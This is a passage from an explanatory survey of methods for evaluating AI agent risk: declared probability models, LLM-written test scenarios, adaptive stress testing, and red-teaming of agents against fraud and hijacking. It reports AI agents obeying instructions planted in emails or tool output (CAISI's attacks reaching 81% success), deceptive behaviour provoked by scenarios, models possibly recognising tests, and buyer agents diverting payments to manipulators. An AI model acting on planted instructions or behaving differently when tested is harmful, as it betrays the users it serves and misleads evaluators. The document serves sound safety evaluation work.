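An evaluator who has neither records nor confident experts can borrow a distribution from a similar process. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a lookalike distribution. The paper's example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse, and delivers them. Without AI, picking takes 10 time units on average. For an AI-driven picking robot, Perrier starts from the kind of distribution used for conventional picking, lowers the average to 8, and adds a 2% chance of drawing from a distribution with very long delays. As data from the real robot arrive, the business can re-estimate the parameters and check whether the borrowed shape still fits.

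All the parameters are hypothetical, and the results depend heavily on how the stages are connected. One version uses a copula, a function that joins separate distributions so that high values tend to occur together. With it, using AI only for picking reduces the average loss in the worst 5% of cases from 50.5 to 44.8. In the other version, each stage moves between working, minor failure and major failure with fixed probabilities, and the same change raises the figure from 129.8 to 165.6. The versions differ in more than how they connect the stages, so it is hard to say what causes the reversal, but a business that had built only one of them would not know about it.

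Perrier's AI forecaster shows why it helps to publish the parameters. It has a 2% chance of making an error that is meant to be extreme, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 3.74 percentage points. But its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, so a typical one is about 8 points. The errors meant to be extreme are therefore, on average, less than half as large as the ordinary ones. Readers can calculate this from the parameters but could not have found it from the results alone.

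#### Leaving it to an authority

Bank supervisors publish a severe recession scenario and require every bank to calculate the losses it would have. No bank can choose a milder scenario, and the results are comparable, but they don't show how likely the losses are.

AI developers have much more freedom. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on a definition. Regulators could instead set a limit on the risk itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. But such a limit would constrain developers little if they could choose the conditions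 under which their systems have to meet it.

### A worked example with two regimes

Duffey's example is small enough to check by hand. A run has 20 steps and starts in a normal regime. At each step, it has a 2% chance of entering an adverse regime, which then lasts until the end of the run. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per adverse step, and the aggressive policy loses an extra 10 when the regime shifts. A run violates the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

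If the shift comes at step k, the run has k − 1 normal steps and 21 − k adverse ones. The totals are

aggressive: 1.2(k − 1) − 2(21 − k) − 10 = 3.2k − 53.2

cautious: 1.0(k − 1) − 2(21 − k) = 3k − 43

The aggressive policy ends on −40.4 if the shift comes at step 4 and −37.2 if it comes at step 5, so it violates the constraint when the shift comes by step 4, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The cautious policy violates it only when the shift comes at step 1, which leaves the policy on exactly −40. The probability of that is 2%. Duffey simulated 200,000 runs of each policy and got violation rates of 7.8% and 2.0%.

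The average totals are almost the same, at 8.80 for the aggressive policy and 8.86 for the cautious one (8.75 and 8.87 in the simulation). Anyone who looked only at averages would miss a fourfold difference in violation probability.

The example also shows the value of running both policies in the same worlds. The aggressive policy finishes 4 ahead in a world with no shift and between 6.2 and 10 behind in a world with one. Most of the variation in each policy's total comes from whether and when the shift happens, and this variation largely cancels out of the difference between the totals when both policies face the same shift. An evaluator who pairs the runs needs about 1/27 as many to estimate the difference in averages to a given precision.

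### Changing the shift probability

Duffey rejects the aggressive policy and accepts the cautious one, but does not say what limit on the violation probability he used. Any limit between 2.0% and 7.8% would produce this result. The table uses an illustrative limit of 5% and his rule of choosing the policy with the higher average among the policies that meet the limit. The figures follow from his payoffs.

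| Chance of a shift per step | Violations, aggressive | Violations, cautious | Average, aggressive | Average, cautious | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 15.9 | 14.1 | Aggressive |
| 1.5% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 12.2 | 11.4 | Cautious |
| 2% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 8.8 | 8.9 | Cautious |
| 3% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 2.6 | 4.3 | Cautious |

Halving the shift probability to 1% makes the aggressive policy acceptable, and the rule then selects it because it has the higher average. The result therefore depends on an unmeasured number, since Duffey chose the original 2% for illustration and did not take it from any real deployment.

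The aggressive policy meets the 5% limit when the shift probability is below about 1.27%, and has the higher average when that probability is below 1/51, or about 1.96%. The limit changes the choice only when the probability is between those two values. At 2%, the averages alone would slightly favour the cautious policy.

Duffey also writes that modest increases in the frequency of adverse regimes can disproportionately affect tail risk while leaving the average largely unchanged. But in his own example, when the shift probability rises from 1% to 2%, the aggressive policy's average falls by 45%, while its CVaR at the 5% level rises by only 9%, from 43.5 to 47.4, though the violation probability roughly doubles.

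The assumption that the adverse regime is permanent matters even more. If it ended after ten steps, a single adverse spell could never violate the constraint. The aggressive policy would finish on −18 even if the spell began at step 1.

### What proponents can reply

An evaluator who replays a year without a shift has in effect set the probability of a shift to zero. Others can object to that assumption only if they can see it, which is probably the best argument for declared models. The argument still holds if a particular number in a model turns out to be wrong.

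Proponents can also ask evaluators to declare the model before they see the results. Otherwise a company that wants the aggressive policy could try 2%, see the policy fail, and settle on 1%.

The next step is backtesting, which compares the model's predictions with what actually happened. Duffey asks whether the generator reproduces known regimes and failures. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make this kind of check possible, because if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, reviewers know to look for the fault, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. They concede that there is currently little data on harm from AI to check models against. Estimating the chance of a rare shift from records is also difficult in itself.

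Where backtesting is weak, the evaluator can still report how the verdict changes with the assumptions. For the two policies, the evaluator could report that the aggressive one meets the 5% limit only if the probability of a shift is below about 1.27% per step. Managers can then discuss whether shifts are that rare without agreeing on a single number. If they can't tell, they can pick the cautious policy, which meets the limit for any shift probability up to 5%.

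This kind of analysis varies only what is in the model. Evaluators can test a different dependence structure, as Perrier's two versions show, but they have to think of it first. Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most ways a system can fail in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems in open-ended environments.

Banks have run into the same difficulty with their scenarios for fraud, cyberattacks and other operational losses. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, a sponsored interview on Risk.net, Nedim Baruh of JPMorganChase says that writing out the factors behind a loss has made the assumptions much easier to challenge, but that expert estimates remain hard to defend because extreme losses are rarely observed. Patrick Naim, who runs the risk-modelling company Elseware, warns against false precision and recommends aiming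 for reasonable orders of magnitude. That is sensible advice, but an order-of-magnitude estimate would not settle the choice between the two policies, because the choice changes when the shift probability falls by less than half.

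## The case for writing and searching for dangerous scenarios

Replay and declared models both start from how often conditions occur. Evaluators who write or search for dangerous scenarios instead look for conditions that make the system fail, fix the failures they find, and consider frequency later, if at all.

The simplest reason to write and search for dangerous scenarios is that severe failures are rare in ordinary use. If a purchasing agent makes a ruinous mistake once in a million orders, an evaluator who draws orders at random needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. An evaluator who suspects that the agent mishandles payment outages can instead write that scenario and run it right away. The argument is stronger for new abilities. When a company first lets its agent sign contracts, it has no past contracts to replay, and any probability it assigns to a dishonest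 contract is largely a guess.

Evaluators can also act on a single reproducible failure without knowing how often it occurs. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a Vietnamese bank whose agent screened new customers for money laundering. In a trial, the agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. Simulated tests then flagged the cause, a name-conversion rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank is legally liable for such misses, however rare.

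Evaluators can use a few failures in one system to improve others too. Qi and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, through 24 hand-written scenarios and found four violations. In two of them, the agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in text that a tool had returned. Although the tests didn't show how often such failures would occur, the team added two safeguards in response. One marks everything a tool returns as untrusted, and the other blocks risky actions until they are approved. Violations fell from four to one. The team then gave 13 other models the same safeguards and tested them on 100 scenarios, 76 of them new. The severity-weighted failure rate fell for every model, from 48% to zero in the best case and from 46% to 44% in the worst. All the tests used the same simulated workplace with five tools, so the safeguards may work less well elsewhere.

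### Writing scenarios with a language model

People write scenarios slowly, so evaluators increasingly use language models to write them. Kumarage and colleagues, for example, built a pipeline that does this for deception and related risks.

1. The researchers pair each risk with types of scenario likely to bring it out. Deception, for example, goes with games in which players hold hidden information.
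2. They write templates for each pairing. A template for a game has to specify the roles, the hidden information, the payoffs and the point at which the model must decide.
3. A language model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, writes a new scenario. The researchers hide earlier ones from it because they expected it to make minor variations on them.
4. A critic checks that the draft gives the tested model a clear choice between acceptable and risky behaviour, and looks for overused plots, such as one in which the monitoring happens to be offline. Rejected drafts go back for revision, up to a fixed number of rounds.
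5. One agent turns the approved scenario into a prompt that never uses words like "test" and offers no multiple-choice answers. Another writes a checklist of warning signs for the model's answer and a second checklist for its reasoning.
6. Each tested model responds to the prompt, and a judge model marks which warning signs are present.

Each warning sign j has a weight w_j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds it and 0 otherwise. The score for a scenario is

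s = Σ c_j w_j / Σ w_j

and a score above 0.3 counts as a detection. If ten signs have equal weights, finding three of them is not a detection and finding four is.

Detection rates range from 14% for GLM-5 to 73% for Qwen3-235B, a fivefold gap that depends partly on this threshold. If one warning sign is enough, the rates become 26% and 74%, and the gap shrinks to about threefold.

Kumarage and colleagues also report that each model's rate of "critical" violations equalled its overall violation rate, and infer that the scenarios provoke substantive misbehaviour. But they define a critical sign as one with a weight of at least 0.7, and on the scale they describe, every sign has a weight of at least 0.7, including ambiguous signs with innocent explanations. The two rates must therefore be equal whatever the models do.

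The ratings of the scenarios also call for some caution. Three language models gave the scenarios an average of 2.92 out of 3 for creating a real opportunity to misbehave, while human experts who checked 70 of them gave 2.34. One of the three models was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had written the scenarios.

The most interesting result is the drop from 71% for GLM-4.7 to 14% for its successor, GLM-5. The researchers cannot tell whether the newer model behaves better or is better at recognising a test. They also warn against treating any of the rates as the risk of a production system, which usually has extra safeguards.

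### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Evaluators who already know which behaviour worries them can study it in more depth. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that starts from a description of one behaviour, such as sycophancy, and a configuration file called a seed. One stage works out what the behaviour involves, and the next writes scenarios to provoke it. In the rollout stage, an agent plays the user and the tools, adapting to the tested model's replies until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. A judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10.

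Bloom measures frequency as the share of conversations that score 7 or more, and severity as the score itself, which reflects how strongly the model showed the behaviour. The score doesn't measure how severe the consequences would be, so flattery that scores 9 may do much less harm than sabotage that scores 7.

Kumarage and colleagues give every model the same prompts and collect one response to each. Bloom's conversations can run for many turns, so they can reveal behaviour that takes time to develop, but they may be quite different for each model. Bloom also has a mode with fixed single-turn prompts for exact comparisons.

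To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to adopt ten odd behaviours and compared them with unaltered versions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the unaltered model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The judge's scores also correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. These results are decent evidence that Bloom can detect when one model shows a behaviour more than another. They cannot confirm how often these behaviours occur in real use, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true prevalence is generally unknown.

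### Deriving tests from written rules

Neither tool shows an evaluator when the scenarios cover enough. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* gets closer by starting from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, regulations and performance measures. For each regulation, the generator creates at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. For a numerical rule, such as the American requirement to report cash transactions above $10,000, it adds cases just above and below the threshold. The evaluator can then count how many regulations the tests cover.

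In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, this method covered 48.3% of regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented users. Full coverage would have been difficult because the generator had access to only 70% of the ontology, a limit meant to keep the check from being circular. However, the method's advantage over simply prompting a language model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is unclear whether the ontology's structure helps much.

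Even full coverage would extend only to the written rules. If the regulations don't specify what a purchasing agent should do when the payment service fails, this method could miss the agent's most expensive mistake.

### Adaptive stress testing

All three pipelines fix each scenario before running the system in it, though Bloom adapts within a conversation. An adaptive search uses each result to choose what to try next. Aviation researchers developed an influential version, adaptive stress testing, to find rare ways for aircraft to come dangerously close to each other.

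Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely failure, because a search for any failure will nearly always find one. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any driving system to avoid the crash.

The method places the tested system in a simulator where a second, learning agent controls the disturbances, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft. Each disturbance x has a declared probability p(x | s) in the current state s. The learning agent receives

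- log p(x | s) at each step, so unlikely disturbances cost it more
- a fixed reward if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the system was from failing.

The last term gives the agent feedback when it gets closer to a failure, which speeds up the search. The logarithms steer the agent toward likely failures, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

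Suppose the purchasing agent loses money if a payment outage coincides with either a fraudulent seller or an honest seller whose account has been hacked. Outages affect 5% of orders, fraudulent sellers 2% and hacked accounts 0.1%, all independently. The fraud route scores ln 0.05 + ln 0.02 = −6.9, and the hacking route scores ln 0.05 + ln 0.001 = −9.9. Both earn the same reward for failure, so the search selects the fraud route for its higher score. That route has a probability of 0.1%, so the total probability of a loss under the declared model is at least 0.1%.

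The search needs no access to the tested system's internals or the simulator's state. It can choose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, and reusing those seeds reproduces the failure exactly. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported their results to its developers. They also built a version that looks for scenarios where a new system fails but its predecessor does not, which would suit a company deciding whether to replace its purchasing agent.

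Later studies support the method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original search algorithm with deep reinforcement learning and found likelier failures more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found more failures, and likelier ones, than their baseline methods did.

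The method is harder to apply to an agent that deals with people. Engineers can estimate the probability of a gust of wind from weather records, but they have no comparable records for estimating the probability that a seller will tell a particular lie in a message. The reward also doesn't depend on how severe a failure is, so a likely loss of $200 would score higher than a slightly less likely loss of $8,000.

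### Sampling in proportion to severity

An evaluator who cares about the size of the loss could search for the largest one. But a search of this kind tends to return many versions of the same disaster. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, avoid this by learning to produce each scenario x with a probability proportional to its score R(x):

P(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′)

Suppose the purchasing agent can fail in three ways, which cost $8,000, $1,000 and $1,000. A perfect maximiser returns the $8,000 failure every time. A proportional sampler returns it 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so 20 draws have an 88% chance of including a given $1,000 failure.

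*Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (Serruya and Katz, 2026) applies the idea to financial crises. Its system, GRID, changes six variables, including interest rates and market volatility, over 12 simulated months. A forecasting model predicts the resulting return on American shares, and GRID scores each scenario by the predicted loss. Limits based on past data stop the variables from moving implausibly fast.

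GRID gave promising but uneven results when tested on the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 crash, with forecasting models trained only on earlier data. Of the four methods compared, it had the highest median predicted loss for the dot-com crash and, narrowly, for 2008, but the lowest for COVID-19. It produced the most varied paths for 2008 and COVID-19 but ranked third for the dot-com crash. In two of the three crises, its worst scenarios were closer to what happened than those of its rivals.

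The forecasting model was poor, and in two of the three crises it did worse than a constant guess at the average return. Serruya and Katz argue that proportional sampling still works well because it draws a range of scenarios instead of concentrating on one mistaken prediction. They found that weaker forecasting models often led to more varied scenarios. But a sampler whose score contained no information would also produce varied scenarios, so the scenarios' resemblance to real crises is better evidence for their argument. Serruya and Katz acknowledge that GRID inherits the forecasting model's blind spots.

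Experience with language models is less encouraging. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that GFlowNets are prone to unstable training and to collapsing onto a few outputs, and that noisy scores in red-teaming worsen the collapse. They propose a more stable version. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) had found that the balance between effective and varied attacks can depend heavily on how the score is scaled.

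Even a perfect sampler of this kind doesn't account for how likely each scenario is, except where limits rule a scenario out. If an $8,000 loss happens once in 100,000 orders and a $1,000 loss once in 1,000, sampling in proportion to severity gives the larger loss 89% of the draws. But the larger loss averages 8 cents per order, compared with $1 for the smaller one, so it accounts for only 7% of expected losses. A company deciding what to fix first would want to know both percentages.

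### What distribution a generator induces

A GFlowNet at least has a stated target. An LLM pipeline has none, but its output still follows a distribution. If the writing model drafts world ω with probability q(ω), and the filter accepts it with probability A(ω), then accepted worlds follow

Q(ω) ∝ q(ω) · A(ω)

The prompt and the writing model determine q, and the critic determines A. Suppose 30% of drafts about the purchasing agent involve fraud. The critic accepts 60% of the fraud drafts and 10% of the honest ones, which it rates as dull. Fraud then makes up 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 72% of the test scenarios, compared with 2% of real orders. If the agent loses money in half of all fraud cases and no others, it fails 36% of the test scenarios but only 1% of real orders.

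The evaluator can correct this by weighting the fraud cases back down to 2%, but only if the invented frauds are as hard to detect as real ones. A language model may write frauds that are more elaborate or more obvious than real ones.

Gupta and colleagues measured several of these influences in Bloom. When they had different models write political questions, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant. The model that runs the conversation also affected the results. When a model was instructed to become steadily more enthusiastic, the gap between the altered and unaltered versions was about six points with most conversation partners, but one point with GPT-5. Removing conversations that seemed unrealistic, invalid or recognisable as tests slightly raised the measured rate of self-preference. Gupta and colleagues therefore say that anyone who cites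 a Bloom result should also cite its seed.

Rankings are more stable than rates, but they can change. When Gupta and colleagues varied the evaluator's reasoning effort, the rankings of four Claude models had an agreement of only 0.38, on a scale where 1 means identical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still showed the least self-preference in nearly every configuration, so a large enough difference between models can persist when the generator changes.

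The mix of scenario types has a similar effect in the work of Kumarage and colleagues. Averaged over models, they detected risky behaviour in 57% of game-theoretic scenarios and 29% of scenarios about awareness of being evaluated. For the same models, a test with four times as many game-theoretic scenarios as evaluation-awareness scenarios would give an overall rate of 51%, and the reverse mix would give 35%.

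Some scenario sets deliberately overrepresent dangerous cases. A guard model, which watches an agent and blocks unsafe actions, needs many unsafe examples to learn from. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a scenario pipeline to train one, with a reviewer that rejected simulated runs that did not show the intended risk. Of the 75,180 training examples, 25% were unsafe and another 30% potentially unsafe.

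### Choosing and weighting the scenarios

Qi and colleagues propose to choose the mix openly. They divide the possible scenarios into regions and estimate, for each region, how often similar situations arise and how much a failure there would cost. They then select the set of scenarios Q that maximises

α Cov(Q) + β Risk(Q) + η Comp(Q) − γ Red(Q)

Cov rewards covering many regions, and Risk rewards including regions with severe consequences. Comp rewards scenarios that combine several pressures, such as a shortage and a payment outage. Red penalises near-duplicates.

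The formula is a useful checklist, especially its term for combined pressures, since the purchasing agent loses money only when two conditions coincide. But Qi and colleagues call it a design principle, "not a fixed optimization recipe", and do not say how to calculate the four terms or set α, β, η and γ. Suppose one set of scenarios scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.4 for risk, another scores 0.5 and 0.9, and they tie on the other terms. With equal weights, the second set wins by 1.4 to 1.3. If coverage counts double, the first wins by 2.2 to 1.9. Two honest evaluators could therefore use the same formula and choose different sets.

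Choosing the scenarios also does not settle how much each should count in the final average. In their experiments, Qi and colleagues assembled the scenarios by hand and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. Compared with ranking the 13 models by a simple count of violations, using these severities reversed the order of only two neighbouring pairs.

The number of scenarios of each kind matters far more. Llama-3.1-8B violated the rules in 17 of the 100 scenarios, all among the 40 that tested safety or social and ethical behaviour, such as refusing to send confidential data to an outsider. If each of these two kinds made up 1% of real use, and the violation rate within each stayed the same, the overall rate would be 0.8% instead of 17%. To find out whether 1% is right, an evaluator would have to consult records of use or declare a probability.

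## Whether counterparties and adversaries can be given probabilities

Records and declared probabilities suit conditions such as payment outages, which happen equally often to weak and strong purchasing agents. But fraudsters can seek out weak agents and change their methods once they learn what works. Replay and declared models still treat a fraudster as a random draw. Security engineers usually assume instead that an attacker will choose whatever does the most damage within a budget of time and money.

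Both approaches are easy to write down. Let p_k(π) be the probability that attack type k succeeds against policy π, and let w_k be that type's share of all attacks. The average-case risk is

R_avg(π) = Σ_k w_k · p_k(π)

For the worst case, let S(B) be the set of strategies σ that an attacker with budget B can carry out:

R_max(π, B) = max over σ in S(B) of P(loss | π, σ)

Suppose three types of fraud succeed against the purchasing agent 1%, 2% and 30% of the time, and the evaluator gives them weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The weighted average success rate is 0.60 × 1% + 0.35 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.8%. An attacker who learns which type works best and uses only that one succeeds 30% of the time, more than ten times the average.

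The two measures can favour different agents. A second agent that falls for each type 4% of the time has a worse average than the first (4% against 2.8%) but a much better worst case (4% against 30%). The first agent keeps the better average only while the third type makes up less than about 9% of attacks, and the attackers choose that share.

### Why the weights move

The profit motive alone can shift the weights. Suppose each attempt costs a fraudster $20 and a success brings in $400. The first two types bring in $4 and $8 per attempt on average, so they lose money, while the third brings in $120. Fraudsters who use the first two will give up or switch, and the third type's share will grow.

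With an adversary, P_G(ω) depends on the policy π, unlike in the earlier notation, because which fraudsters turn up and what they try depends on which agent is buying. No record from before the agent's release can contain the resulting distribution.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an agent's resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The agent in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) used an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in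 three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about where the agent works.

The known attacks were in effect a record of what had worked before. An evaluator who only replayed them would have reported about one seventh of the success rate that a team studying the model could achieve.

Worst cases have their own weakness, since they may not distinguish one system from another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Asking only whether a determined attacker can succeed would therefore give the same answer for all 13. Yet the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. A company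 choosing a model would want to know about these differences, even though they come from an average over whoever entered the contest.

No one observes R_max directly either. The 81% is the best that one team managed, so the true worst case for an attacker with the same resources is at least that high. Evaluators can improve the search with little extra effort by reusing attacks that worked on other models. In the contest data, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round, so a collection of attacks that beat weak models is a poor test of a strong one.

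### What an attacker's budget buys

R_max can only rise as the budget grows, so a worst-case figure means little without a stated budget. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a small budget in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. The AI agent in their study is the attacker's tool instead of the target, but the question is the same. Their agent, built on an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 58% of 36 security exercises from a high-school competition at the first attempt.

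They then allowed an imagined attacker eight hours on one H100 AI processor, costing under $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge, but could make more attempts, allow more steps in each, rewrite the prompt after a failure, train the model on its own successes, or have the model redesign the agent's workflow. The success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 80%, and rewriting the prompt helped most. Some of this gain arises because the baseline allows one attempt and the best result allows several, which is the right comparison for an attacker who can retry.

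Not every attacker can be given a probability. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account, from targets the attacker can reset, such as a file on his own computer. Against the first kind, they assume he gets one attempt and must prepare beforehand. Training a model or redesigning a workflow takes practice tasks and many trial runs, so an attacker with a small budget can do little of either. Wei and colleagues recommend that assessors keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the success rate levels off, and show that it has done so. This would give readers a curve of risk against budget.

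If a purchasing agent runs on a publicly available model, a fraudster can build a rough copy, practise on it, and use only his best method on the real agent. He can do this even if the marketplace bans sellers after one complaint. An evaluator who models such a ban by giving the simulated fraudster a single attempt should still let him practise first.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 25 attempts 72% of the time, but this figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. When CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, the rate after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%. But the tasks varied widely in difficulty, and repeating an attack that hardly ever works does little to raise its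 success rate.

The same could be true of the purchasing agent. Suppose a fraud works 10% of the time on half of the agent's product categories and never on the other half. A single attempt in a random category succeeds 5% of the time, but 25 attempts in the same random category succeed at least once only 46% of the time. With an average success rate of 5%, the highest chance an attacker can have of succeeding at least once in 25 such attempts is 72%.

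In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than repeating it. So an evaluator who wants to turn a single-attempt rate into a risk has to say how many attempts the attacker gets and what he does between them.

An average over tasks also hides differences in what the attacker gains. CAISI's five tasks ranged from getting the agent to send a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI notes that the data theft succeeded less often but is serious enough to need defences anyway.

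### Simulated users and real people

Most of the people an agent deals with, such as honest customers, do not study its weaknesses or try to make it fail, so it makes sense to describe them by a probability distribution. The distribution is hard to get right because evaluators usually have a language model play the customer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce, but researchers have since made several.

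Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They replaced its simulated customer with 451 people across 165 tasks, and separately with 31 language models. The service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable simulator.

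The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely pushed back. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote a short one. However, the agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions. The human figure is also imperfect, because the participants were paid to play a role and may have cared less about the outcome than real customers would.

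In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave one model acting as a simulator a prompt describing how people behave, based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. The best simulator scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

A simulator can also get the average nearly right because its errors cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks where simulated users had succeeded in none of five runs to tasks where they had succeeded in all five. This selection made the simulated average 50%. Participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time, but when compared level by level, the simulated and human success rates differed by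 15.1 percentage points on average.

On the hardest tasks, where simulated users had never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of this gap would have appeared even with a perfect simulator, because a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of five straight failures. The gap is harder to explain by chance on tasks of middling difficulty, where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time and people succeeded 39% of the time.

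The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, with an average gap of 20.3 points against 11.7. The agent also succeeded less often with the first group (39.4% against 50.6%). Even in tests without people, the choice of simulator affected the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the same agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks moved from 67% to 76%.

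### Checking the simulator

An evaluator could try to catch these problems by scoring the simulator itself. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores work by planting ten faults in a simulator. In one, the simulated user approved broken work. In another, it pursued a different goal from the real person it represented, and in a third it favoured one agent. Scoring methods adapted from three earlier studies detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None detected the favouritism, although it changed how the agents ranked. Simulated users who accepted broken work received higher combined scores than the unaltered ones.

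The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults. They developed it in response to the gaps they had found, so faults planted by someone else would be a fairer test.

They found that a simulated population can match the real one in its overall patterns even when its individual users have the wrong goals. As with fraud and outages earlier, every total can be right while the combinations that cause losses are missing.

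Simulated users are better for ranking agents than for measuring how well each one performs. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did. That result covers only mathematics tutoring and document writing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. SimulatorArena's simulator came closest to the reference ranking of agents, but the team's own simulator was the most faithful to real users. A simulator that ranks two agents correctly may still give the wrong failure rate for both.

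Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative to repeating every test with people. The evaluator runs the full set of tasks in simulation, has people do a smaller set that covers easy and hard cases, and reports whether the conclusions hold.

### Markets of simulated agents

The other party may increasingly be an AI agent too. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulates this with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. In some runs, businesses tried to manipulate the buyers with fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several tactics, and planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulator. A single probability of successful manipulation would therefore describe none of these buyers well.

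The buyers also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying quickly, but in the least biased case they report, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13%, a four- to fivefold advantage.

These markets were static, meaning that no agent learned from earlier sales. A real seller who noticed the bias would reply faster. Suppose three sellers answer each of the purchasing agent's requests, each has an independent 2% chance of being a fraudster, and the agent always takes the first offer. If the replies arrive in random order, the agent chooses a fraudster 2% of the time. If fraudsters always reply first, it chooses one whenever at least one of the three sellers is a fraudster, which happens 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of the time. An evaluator who knew the exact share of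 fraudsters but assumed random order would therefore underestimate how often the agent chooses one by a factor of about three.

### From an organisation's own agents to strangers

How well an evaluator can model the other agents depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations.

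In the first case, one organisation runs every agent. It can watch them all together in a test environment, so it doesn't need to guess who the counterparties are. Testing is still hard, because the agents adapt to each other, the number of possible states grows rapidly with each agent added, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

In the second, several organisations share a platform and a set of rules. The company cannot inspect its partners' agents or copy them into its own tests. Reid and colleagues recommend joint testing, with each partner contributing its real agent. Where this is impossible, the company can simulate "a distribution of counterparty agents", perhaps using other copies of its own agent. They warn that this is less valid and depends heavily on the company's assumptions. Copies of one agent probably also share its blind spots, so the test would miss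 any trick that the agent does not produce itself.

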